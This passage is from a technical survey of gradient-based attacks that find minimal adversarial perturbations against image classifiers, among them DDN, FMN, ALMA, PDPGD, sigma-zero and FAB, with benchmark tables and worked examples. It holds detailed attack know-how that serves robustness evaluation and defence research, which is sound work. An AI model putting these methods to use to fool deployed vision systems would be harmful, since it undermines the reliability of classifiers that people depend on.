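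The radius rule can make the perturbation too large. In the example, f always falls faster than the linear model predicts, so the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is above 1 and the radius keeps growing. If the radius doubles each time, the attack crosses the boundary on its third step with a perturbation of 0.70, which is larger than DeepFool's.

Yao and colleagues tested a version with a small fixed radius, tuned by hand, and one that adapts its radius. The figures below are average l2 perturbations as a percentage of the image's own length:

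| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 12% to 24% larger than the adaptive attack's on these CIFAR-10 networks. When both attacks had to reach the class with the farthest boundary, the difference grew to 67% to 79% across the four networks tested, as expected if the linear estimate gets worse with distance. The paper claims that its worst-case perturbation on the wide ResNet was 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's in this test, but its table lists 6.23% and 8.74%, a factor of 1.4.

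On ResNet-50, the trust-region attack took 1.02 seconds per image and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 27.04. DeepFool was faster than both. The Carlini–Wagner search appears not to have been run at full strength, since its ImageNet averages were worse than DeepFool's. Its worst-case perturbation on ResNet-50 was still the smallest, at 1.1%, compared with 1.5% for the trust-region attack with a fixed radius, 2.3% with an adaptive radius, and 3.0% for DeepFool.

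### What the Hessian added

To test the full quadratic model, Yao and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth unit whose second derivative is not zero. They found each step with the Lanczos algorithm, which works in a Krylov subspace and can handle negative curvature. With the radius fixed at 1, the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks fell as follows:

| Steps | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order |
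|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.63% | 47.84% | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 3 | 22.24% | 21.49% | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 5 | 8.13% | 7.39% | 2.61% | 1.79% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.44% |

Using the Hessian never lowered accuracy by more than two points beyond what the gradient achieved, and on the fully connected network the first second-order step was slightly worse. Both attacks had the same limit on total perturbation length in each row, so the comparison is fair on perturbation size but not on the number of queries. A first-order step takes two queries, and even one Hessian-vector product doubles that. An attacker could use the same queries for twice as many gradient steps of half the length, which might follow the curvature just as well, but the paper did not test this.

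### Newton directions

The same researchers' Hessian study had tried a more direct use of second derivatives. Where FGSM moves along the sign of the loss gradient g, the Hessian version in Yao and colleagues moves along the sign of H⁻¹g. An l2 version moves a fixed distance along H⁻¹g itself. They solved for H⁻¹g approximately with conjugate gradients. These are the accuracies left on ordinary networks, with l-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.02 and l2 limits of 2.8 and 1.2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10:

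| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, sign step | 60.4% | 15.3% |
| Hessian, sign step | 82.0% | 29.6% |
| Gradient, l2 step | 14.3% | 12.4% |
| Hessian, l2 step | 33.2% | 22.9% |

The paper describes the second-order attack as looking good on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10, but in its figures the attack does worse than the gradient attack on both datasets. The MNIST results may have other problems, since a ten-step sign attack left accuracy at 77.3%, higher than the one-step version did.

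Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results. The first is that the loss Hessian has low rank. With at most ten non-zero eigenvalues in 3,072 dimensions, it has no inverse, and a solver that divides by curvatures close to zero magnifies rounding errors. The second is that the Hessian attacks are designed to raise the loss, when they should move the input toward the decision boundary.

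In the curved example, the Newton direction is worse than the gradient even though the Hessian is exact and invertible. With −f as the loss, g is (1, 4), the curvatures are 2 and 8, and H⁻¹g is (0.5, 0.5). Moving along (1, 1) reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.558, compared with 0.466 along the gradient. Newton's method takes shorter steps in strongly curved directions, which helps an optimiser settle into a minimum. An attacker climbing out of a minimum should instead move further in those directions, because strong upward curvature makes the loss rise sooner. The exact solution under the quadratic model therefore points more towards the second coordinate than the gradient does.

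### Gradients at nearby random points

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second-order attack on adversarially trained networks, whose loss is nearly flat around each image x. If the gradient at x is zero, the quadratic model of the loss reduces to ½δ·Hδ, where δ is the perturbation and H is the Hessian, and the best direction is the one with the strongest curvature. The attack approximates this direction with one round of power iteration from a random vector d, using a finite difference of gradients to estimate Hd. Because the gradient at x is assumed to be zero, this estimate is proportional to the gradient at x + d. The attack averages this gradient over many random vectors and takes a PGD step along the result.

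The new attack was much stronger than ordinary PGD on two MNIST networks trained against l-infinity perturbations. With an l2 limit of 4.0, the Mądry network had 92.8% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under the new attack. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, had 91.7% under PGD and 3.2% under the new attack. An l2 size of 4.0 is large for MNIST, but a limit of 2.0 still reduced accuracy to 41%. When training and attack used the same norm, the new attack lowered accuracy by at most ten percentage points more than PGD, and usually by about one. Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10.

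The success probably comes from averaging gradients rather than from the Hessian. In the quadratic model, the gradient at x + d is g + Hd, and the random vectors d average to zero, so averaging many gradients removes Hd and leaves g. The result is a smoothed gradient, of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues later used against k-Winners-Take-All. Smoothing helps when the gradient at the image is misleading, and Square Attack's results suggest that it is for the Mądry MNIST network under l2.

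### The Hessian-free attack of 2022

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, return to the Newton direction H⁻¹g but repeat the step several times. They solve for the direction with GMRES (the generalised minimal residual method), a Krylov solver that works even when H has negative eigenvalues. The solver starts from the gradient and adds Hessian-vector products until the error falls below a threshold. Like PGD, the attack has a fixed perturbation budget and projects its result back into the allowed set.

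They report these accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Training | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hessian-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with PGD | 42.9% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| TRADES | 45.4% | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| SOAR, a second-order regulariser | 56.1% | 19.7% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial, with Hessian-free examples | 54.7% | 46.0% | 49.3% |

The attack beat AutoAttack by one to two points on the first two models but did worse on the other two. It greatly overestimated SOAR's robustness, so it cannot replace a varied set of attacks. The MNIST results are hard to reconcile with earlier work. At the same limit of about 0.03, PGD supposedly reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 97.8% to 0.06%, although Carlini and Wagner's iterated sign attack had needed an average perturbation of 0.14 even for the easiest target. The networks differed, but the MNIST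 limit may also have been larger than the paper states.

Qian and colleagues emphasise that their attack needs fewer than four iterations where PGD needs 7 or 20, but it takes more queries. At the error thresholds they recommend, GMRES uses 65 to 117 matrix-vector products per iteration on CIFAR-10, so three iterations take roughly 400 to 700 queries, while 20 steps of PGD take 40. For ImageNet-sized images, three iterations take about 4,500 to 8,000 queries. Elsewhere they write that 15 products are enough for small images, which would reduce the CIFAR-10 figure to about 100.

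The number of products is suspiciously high. For a ReLU network with ten classes, the rank limit means the solver can find at most 11 independent directions, so the other 50 or more probably come from rounding errors or from finite differences that cross into a neighbouring linear region.

The second-order attack papers from 2018 to 2022 compare methods by iterations, running time or perturbation limits, but none compares a gradient attack with a Hessian attack at the same number of passes. They therefore leave open whether second derivatives are worth computing under a common query budget.

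### Proving that an adversarial example is the closest

Curvature can also establish that an attack has found the true minimum. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, take f to be the difference between the correct logit and one wrong logit, and define

d(λ) = the minimum over δ of ½‖δ‖₂² + λf(x + δ).

On the boundary, f is zero and the expression equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all δ, d(λ), cannot be higher than that, so √(2d(λ)) is a lower bound on the distance when d(λ) is positive. The bound is useful only if the attacker can find the global minimum, and gradient descent on a network may stop at a local one.

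A limit on the curvature of f removes this danger. If no eigenvalue of f's Hessian is ever below −K, then ½‖δ‖₂² + λf is convex for λ between 0 and 1/K, because the upward curvature of the first term outweighs any downward curvature of the second. Every local minimum is then global. If the best λ in this range gives a point on the boundary, the lower bound equals the distance to that point, and no boundary point for that class can be closer.

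In the curved example, K is 8, so λ can be at most 0.125. The minimal perturbation has λ = 0.0598, which is within this range, so the method proves that 0.464 is the minimum. The point on the opposite side of the ellipse, (0.816, −0.913), also satisfies the perpendicular condition, but the method does not certify it because its λ is 0.194. If the defender could show only that K is at most 20, λ could not exceed 0.05. The best point would then fall short of the boundary, and the method would give only a lower bound of 0.453 on the distance.

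Singla and Feizi compute K, a bound on the network's curvature, from its weights. A sigmoid unit's second derivative is at most about 0.096 in absolute value. If a network has a single hidden unit with input weights (3, 4), and its output weights for the two classes differ by 2, then K is 2 × 0.096 × (3² + 4²), or about 4.8. With more layers, the calculation multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, so the bound grows quickly and usually far exceeds the real curvature. They therefore add K to the training loss as a penalty. Unlike CURE, which penalises an estimate of the curvature near each training image, this method penalises a bound that holds for every input.

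The table gives the share of MNIST test images for which they found a provably closest point on the boundary:

| Sigmoid network | Accuracy, no penalty | Share proven | Accuracy, with penalty | Share proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

A related calculation fixes the perturbation budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation. For an l2 perturbation of size 0.5, it found the provably worst case for every image on all three penalised networks. Without the penalty, it did so for 5.05% of images on the two-layer network and for none on the others.

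These proofs cover only the boundary with the runner-up class, and another class's boundary could be closer. Proving the overall minimum would require running the method against every wrong class. When the method finds no exact distance for an image, it still gives a certificate, but on an ordinary four-layer network the certified distance averaged only 0.005, compared with 0.195 for CROWN, which uses bounds on the slope. A small penalty raised the average to 1.05, while CROWN's reached 0.41. The exact method does not apply to ReLU networks, because their sharp bends have no finite curvature limit.

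## 2018–2026: Attacks that adjust the perturbation size as they run

The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a whole optimisation for each penalty weight it tries, and a fixed-budget attack such as PGD needs a new run for each perturbation size. Since 2018, several attacks have avoided these repeated runs by adjusting the allowed size, or the weight on it, after every gradient step. They reduce the size if the model misclassifies the perturbed image and increase it if the model classifies the image correctly. A single run then crosses the decision boundary repeatedly while the direction of the perturbation improves, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Most of these attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations take 200 queries.

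### Decoupling Direction and Norm

The Decoupling Direction and Norm attack (DDN), from 2018, works under l2. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the current image and rescale it to length α.
2. Add it to the perturbation.
3. Multiply the size ε by 0.95 if the model misclassifies the current image, and by 1.05 if it does not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

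The perturbation size starts at 1. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, slowly at the start and end of the run and faster in the middle.

Suppose that the boundary is 0.97 away in every direction the attack tries. The model gets the original image right, so the first size is 1.05. The next three iterations go like this:

| Current size | Result | Next size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | success | 0.9975 |
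| 0.9975 | success | 0.9476 |
| 0.9476 | failure | 0.9950 |

One success and one failure together multiply the perturbation size by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. Each time the attack alternates between success and failure, it therefore tests sizes 0.25% smaller, so it searches more finely than in 5% steps.

The size rule uses only the label, so there is no penalty weight to choose. A good weight is hard to guess because it varies widely from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* recorded the best weight the Carlini–Wagner search found for each MNIST image, and these ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher weights.

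The perturbation's direction also stops changing when the gradient at the end point lies along it, because step 2 then changes only the perturbation's length and step 4 undoes that change. At the boundary, this alignment makes the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary, as a minimal l2 perturbation must be. DeepFool does not enforce this condition.

DDN's developers chose the 5% factor for runs of 100 iterations. A hundred consecutive reductions take the size from 1 to 0.0059, close to the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is changing one value by 1/255. Reaching a typical CIFAR-10 distance of 0.13 takes about 40 reductions, so a short run spends much of its time getting to the right size.

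These are median l2 distances on ordinary networks, with failures counted as very large distances:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 iterations | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 90,000 iterations | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| DeepFool | 2.291 | 0.150 | 0.266 |

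Cutting DDN from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its perturbations only about 1% larger. On ImageNet, the 100-iteration DDN run took about ten minutes for 1,000 images, while the long Carlini–Wagner run took more than 35 hours.

DeepFool had the smallest median on ImageNet, although its mean was higher than that of DDN's long run. DDN's median may have been larger because it rounded its images to 256 levels at every iteration. An l2 perturbation of 0.32 spread evenly over Inception v3's 268,203 inputs changes each by about 0.0006, less than a third of the smallest change that survives rounding.

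Short runs are more likely to overestimate the minimal perturbation when the decision boundary is far away. When DDN targeted the hardest of 100 classes for each ImageNet image, its mean perturbation was 1.71 after 100 iterations, about 40% larger than the 1.22 it reached after 1,000.

The same paper ran DDN for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained networks. For the Mądry networks, the median perturbation on MNIST was 1.90 with DDN, 2.11 with the long Carlini–Wagner search and 5.29 with DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 0.588, 0.605 and 0.958, in the same order. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered the MNIST median to 1.83, so DDN had missed some closer adversarial examples.

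DDN is fast enough to use during training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN's adversarial examples, with perturbation sizes capped at 1, kept 67.6% accuracy under attack at an l2 limit of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the Mądry network. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against l-infinity perturbations.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity. Their attack, FMN, replaces the training loss with the margin m, which avoids the vanishing gradients of very confident networks. It also replaces DDN's fixed starting size with an estimate. The rule for ε has three cases:

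- No success so far: ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q
- A success earlier, but a failure now: multiply ε by 1 + γ
- A success now: multiply ε by 1 − γ, or use the smallest successful size so far if that is lower

The fraction in the first case is the linear formula for the distance to the boundary, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. Like DeepFool's step, it does not depend on the scale of the logits. The factor γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.0001, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. The step length falls in the same way.

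On the curved example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², with the l2 norm, γ = 0.3 and a step length of 1, the first three iterations from (0.5, 0.5) are:

| Iteration | Calculation of ε | ε | Point reached | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 2.75/4.12 | 0.667 | (0.662, 1.147) | −1.70 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.667 | 0.467 | (0.586, 0.959) | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.467 | 0.327 | (0.553, 0.823) | 0.99 |

The first point is the one DeepFool returns. The second perturbation is, partly by luck, less than 1% longer than the minimum of 0.464. The third, of size 0.327, fails, so the next size is 1.3 × 0.327 = 0.425. With γ = 0.05, getting from 0.667 to 0.466 would take seven reductions. DDN's rule, starting from 1.05, would need 15 reductions to reach 0.486, and the next would fall just short of the boundary.

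After each gradient step, FMN projects the perturbation onto the set of perturbations no larger than ε. For l2 and l-infinity, the projection is the same as in PGD. For l1, it subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every entry, stopping at zero, until the absolute values sum to no more than ε. With ε = 0.5, (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0). For l0, it keeps the ε entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so with ε = 1 the same perturbation becomes (0, −0.4, 0).

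DDN stretches a perturbation that is shorter than ε, but FMN does not. Stretching would not help with the l0 norm, because multiplying a perturbation by a constant does not change the number of non-zero entries.

FMN always measures its gradient step by l2 length, even when it minimises another norm. A step of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each entry by only 0.018, so Pintor and colleagues tried starting lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 for l-infinity.

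### How quickly FMN converges

The next table gives FMN's median perturbation after 1,000 iterations and the number of iterations it took to come within 10% of that value. Both adversarially trained networks are from Mądry and colleagues.

| Norm | Plain MNIST: size | Iterations | Adversarially trained MNIST: size | Iterations | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10: size | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
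| l0 | 7 | 22 | 9 | 82 | 8 | 48 |
| l1 | 5.57 | 21 | 2.95 | 363 | 3.04 | 48 |
| l2 | 1.41 | 16 | 1.23 | 94 | 0.61 | 28 |
| l-infinity | 0.134 | 9 | 0.339 | 10 | 0.032 | 22 |

By this measure, 100 iterations are usually enough, but not for l1 on the adversarially trained MNIST network. On a fourth MNIST network, trained for provable robustness, FMN needed 631 iterations for l1 and 190 for l2. DDN needed 474 for l2 but found a smaller perturbation, 0.79 compared with FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image hinder FMN's first steps on such models.

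Reaching the sizes in the table also takes more queries than it appears to. For each image, the researchers tried six combinations of settings from each of two starting points and kept the best result. These twelve runs of 1,000 iterations take 24,000 queries per image. With one configuration for all images, FMN's median perturbation size on the adversarially trained MNIST network rose from 9 to 33 for l0, from 2.95 to 4.18 for l1 and from 1.23 to 1.42 for l2. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which had the closest l0 result, went from 8 to 152, so FMN was still much less sensitive to its settings.

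On some networks, FMN's l2 perturbations were no smaller than DDN's. With one configuration for all images, the median perturbation on the plain MNIST network was 1.47 for DDN and 1.61 for FMN. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 0.66 for DDN and 0.67 for FMN. FMN's median was much smaller on the adversarially trained MNIST network, at 1.42 compared with 2.01 for DDN.

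### ALMA: a penalty weight that changes at every step

An attack can also keep the penalty term and adjust its weight during the run. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted a standard method for constrained optimisation in this way. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ).

D is the distance from the original image. h is AutoAttack's DLR loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the model is right. P is a penalty with weight μ, and ρ controls how sharply it curves:

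P = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 for h ≥ 0, and P = μh/(1 − ρh) for h < 0.

At each iteration, ALMA measures the slope of P at the current h and moves the weight μ part of the way towards it. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 1.88 at h = 0.4, on the correct side of the boundary, and 0.51 at h = −0.4, on the wrong side. If the new μ is 90% old μ and 10% slope, it becomes 1.088 in the first case and 0.951 in the second. On the boundary the slope equals μ, so μ stops changing.

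DDN makes the same adjustment whether an attempt fails narrowly or widely, whereas ALMA's weight changes more when the image is far from the boundary. This makes ALMA less stable. On one MNIST image, the weight spiked repeatedly without averaging, and the final perturbation was 2.13, compared with 1.71 with averaging.

Two more rules help ALMA find its first adversarial example. Every ten iterations, ALMA raises ρ by 20% if it has not yet found one and h has not fallen by at least 5%. The step size stays constant until ALMA finds one, then decays to a hundredth of its starting value.

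ALMA needs no projection, so it can minimise other differentiable distances, such as LPIPS, which compares images by their features inside a neural network.

### Cutting the run from 1,000 iterations to 100

Rony and colleagues tested DDN, FMN and ALMA at both lengths, which correspond to 200 and 2,000 queries. The table gives median l2 distances, with the 100-iteration result first:

| Network | DDN | FMN | ALMA |
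|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 1.39 / 1.37 | 1.53 / 1.39 | 1.38 / 1.32 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 2.17 / 1.91 | 2.24 / 1.99 | 1.74 / 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 1.46 / 0.97 | 2.14 / 1.34 | 4.96 / 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.67 |

On the network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that aims for provable robustness, the short runs gave perturbations about 50% larger than the long runs for DDN, 60% larger for FMN and nearly four times as large for ALMA. DDN may have an advantage there because its starting size of 1 happens to be close to the final distance. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the long runs' extra 900 iterations made almost no difference.

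For l1, the short runs did worse:

| Network | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 6.50 / 6.39 | 6.77 / 6.23 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 42.02 / 8.28 | 6.16 / 5.32 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | none / 3.50 | 27.94 / 5.65 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 1.01 / 0.98 | 1.26 / 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 4.70 / 4.64 | 5.20 / 4.75 |

FMN's main weakness in short runs is that it finds no adversarial example for many images. On the CROWN-IBP network, the short run succeeded on slightly less than half of the images, so it has no median. On the TRADES network, FMN's l1 success rate was 50.3% after 100 iterations and 98.3% after 1,000. Even on the plain MNIST network, the short l2 run failed on 18% of the images.

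ALMA nearly always succeeds but can return a perturbation far larger than necessary. On three ImageNet networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially, its typical median l1 perturbation was 19.8 after 100 iterations and 12.1 after 1,000. The corresponding figures for FMN were 8.4 and 7.6, though it failed on about 6% of the images. With LPIPS as the distance, ALMA's typical median on CIFAR-10 was four times as large after 100 iterations as after 1,000. Rony and colleagues, who developed ALMA, advise against running it for only a few iterations.

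An older attack can succeed far less often than a newer one even with many more queries. On the CROWN-IBP network, the Carlini–Wagner search used 180,000 queries per image and succeeded on 2.6% of the images, while DDN succeeded on 94.3% with 200. APGD with a search over perturbation budgets was still very accurate on the plain MNIST network, which is easier to attack. Its median perturbation size was 1.31, slightly below ALMA's 1.32, but it used about 26,000 queries.

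### Primal-dual attacks and the proximal step

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the search as a game between two players. The first changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its size and the loss log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. The second sets the weights, raising the weight on the loss while the model classifies the input correctly and lowering it while the model misclassifies the input. As in DDN, this adjustment depends only on the predicted label.

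Gradient descent on this sum works badly for l1 and not at all for l0. The gradient of the l1 norm has the same size for a large entry and a tiny one, so small entries jump back and forth across zero without settling on it. The l0 count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives some vector v, and then replaces v with the vector u that minimises

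λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂².

This is called a proximal step. It finds a smaller perturbation close to v, and it takes little computation for the common norms.

For l1, the proximal step is the same shrinking step that the elastic-net attack uses, but without the outer search over penalty weights. With λ = 0.05, it turns (0.30, −0.12, 0.04) into (0.25, −0.07, 0).

For l0, each non-zero entry adds λ to the objective, while setting an entry v to zero adds v²/2. The step therefore removes entries whose magnitude is at most √(2λ) and, unlike the l1 step, leaves larger entries unchanged. With λ = 0.005, the threshold is 0.1, and the same vector becomes (0.30, −0.12, 0). For colour images, Matyasko and Chau apply the threshold to the largest of a pixel's three changes and keep or remove the whole pixel, so that the attack minimises the number of changed pixels.

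They ran 500 iterations from each of 10 or 100 random starts, and then another 500 from the best result. That comes to about 11,000 or 101,000 queries. They report averages over successful attacks instead of medians. On CIFAR-10 the averages were:

| Norm | Network | 10 starts | 100 starts | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 (pixels) | plain | 3.16 | 2.86 | 3.98 |
| l0 (pixels) | adversarially trained | 4.38 | 3.99 | 5.76 |
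| l1 | plain | 2.67 | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| l1 | adversarially trained | 5.38 | 5.09 | 5.63 |
| l2 | plain | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| l2 | adversarially trained | 0.699 | 0.695 | 0.715 |
| l-infinity | plain | 0.0055 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| l-infinity | adversarially trained | 0.0234 | 0.0232 | 0.0237 |

The gain is large for l0, moderate for l1 and very small for the other two norms, which suggests the proximal step matters most where gradients are least useful. Using a tenth as many starts made the perturbations about 10% larger for l0 and 3% to 6% larger for l1.

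Restarts account for some of PDPGD's advantage on difficult networks. On an MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations, PDPGD's l2 perturbations averaged 1.11 with 10 starts, compared with 1.12 for FAB with 100 starts and 1.71 for DDN with one start and 10,000 iterations. On the same network, PDPGD's l0 attack with 10 starts changed 4.27 pixels on average, while CornerSearch, an l0 attack that uses only the model's outputs, changed 3.85. The smaller average from an attack that doesn't use gradients suggests that the network masks its gradients.

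### σ-zero: a smooth count with a moving threshold

σ-zero, a 2024 attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues, handles only l0. It replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth function,

the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all entries.

An unchanged entry contributes 0 and a large change contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The slope is about 16.5 at 0.01 and about 0.016 at 0.5, so gradient descent pushes small changes back towards zero and barely affects the large ones, which contribute most to changing the label. The l1 penalty pushes both towards zero equally.

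The attack divides this sum by the number of inputs, adds the margin (counted as zero once the model is wrong) and follows the gradient of the total. It rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1.

A smooth penalty alone leaves many entries that are tiny but not zero, and each would count in full toward the perturbation size. After every step, σ-zero sets all entries smaller than a threshold τ to zero. It raises τ if the perturbation fools the model, to remove more entries, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.30 and changes by 0.01 at a time. The perturbation (0.5, 0.305, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.305, 0). If this fools the model, τ rises to 0.31, and the second entry will also be set to zero unless the next gradient step enlarges it. If it doesn't fool the model, τ falls to 0.29, and more entries can stay nonzero. The changes to τ get smaller during the run, along with the step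 size.

FMN adjusts its estimate of how many perturbation entries to keep, which must be a whole number, and always keeps the largest ones. In σ-zero, the threshold τ determines how many entries remain, so one change in τ can remove no entries or several. PDPGD also uses a threshold, but controls it with the same weight that balances perturbation size against loss.

### Spreading out an l1 perturbation

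In practice, l1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, much as the linear formula puts the whole change into one entry. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks depend on this concentration. They kept the total l1 budget, capped the change to any one entry at c, and ran FMN and two fixed-budget attacks, APGD and SLIDE.

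Capping the size of each entry changes the projection. Suppose the proposed perturbation is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and the l1 budget is 0.4. The ordinary projection subtracts 0.2 from each absolute value, stopping at zero, and gives (0.3, −0.1, 0). With a cap of 0.2, the joint projection subtracts only 0.1 and then limits each entry to the cap, which gives (0.2, −0.2, 0). This moves some of the budget from the first entry to the second. Clipping the ordinary result afterwards would give (0.2, −0.1, 0) and leave a quarter of the budget unused. In the experiments, using the joint projection at every step kept the success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping at the end did.

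The six FMN results on ordinary networks, listed below, use a budget of 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet. Each cap is the lowest one tested that kept at least 95% of the original success rate.

| Dataset and network | Cap × 255 | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in median largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 95.98% | 92.29% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 16 | 96.40% | 94.97% | 67% |
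| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 96.15% | 92.41% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 2 | 92.22% | 89.87% | 90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8 | 89.69% | 88.77% | 84% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 16 | 76.00% | 74.00% | 78% |

Large changes to single entries therefore matter much less than the linear case suggests. With each change capped at 8/255, an attack must alter at least 638 entries to use the whole ImageNet budget, yet FMN lost less than one percentage point. Many entries must be nearly as useful to the attacker as the best one.

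These results give little reason to add a cap to an attack that looks for the smallest l1 perturbation. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so adding the cap can only increase the true minimum or leave it unchanged. FMN's success rate also fell in all six rows. Shirian and colleagues present the cap as a way of evaluating attacks and do not propose a new attack.

APGD is a partial exception, since its success rate on the ImageNet vision transformer (ViT-B/16) rose from 63.50% to 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The cap only removes candidate perturbations, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples within its budget. A capped run could therefore be a useful extra start for an attack that gets stuck, and its result would still be a valid upper bound on the l1 distance. The cap's effect varied more on adversarially trained networks, so an evaluator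 would have to choose the cap separately for each model and attack.

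## 2019–2024: Attacks that project back towards the original input

DeepFool reaches the decision boundary in very few queries, but after its first step it doesn't take the original image into account. DDN and FMN find smaller perturbations by running for hundreds of steps. Three attacks from 2019 to 2024 keep DeepFool's flat approximation of the boundary and use it to bring the result closer to the original image.

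### FAB: projection within the pixel box

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, presented FAB, which works for l1, l2 and l-infinity. Like DeepFool, it linearises the boundary of every wrong class at the current point x and picks the nearest one, w·z + b = 0. It then solves

minimise ‖z − x‖_p subject to w·z + b = 0 and z ∈ [0, 1]^d.

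DeepFool ignores the pixel bounds when projecting and clips afterwards, which can move the point off the linearised boundary. Suppose x is (0.9, 0.5) and the boundary is z₁ + z₂ = 1.8. The nearest point under l2 is (1.1, 0.7), and clipping to [0, 1] changes it to (1, 0.7), whose sum is 1.7. FAB's projection gives (1, 0.8), which is on the boundary. This projection takes about as long as sorting d numbers, much less than a pass through a large network. If no valid image lies on the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel box closest to it.

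### The pull, the backward step and the final search

FAB projects both the current point xᵢ and the original image x₀ onto the linearised boundary. Writing P for this projection, the next point is a weighted average:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x₀).

P(x₀) gives the shortest perturbation if the boundary is flat. But FAB computes the linear approximation at xᵢ, and it may be wrong as far away as P(x₀), so FAB gives P(x₀) only a small weight α. This weight is the distance from xᵢ to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of the distances from xᵢ and x₀ to it, capped at 0.1. With distances of 0.02 and 0.48, α is 0.04. FAB also lengthens both moves by 5% so that they cross the boundary.

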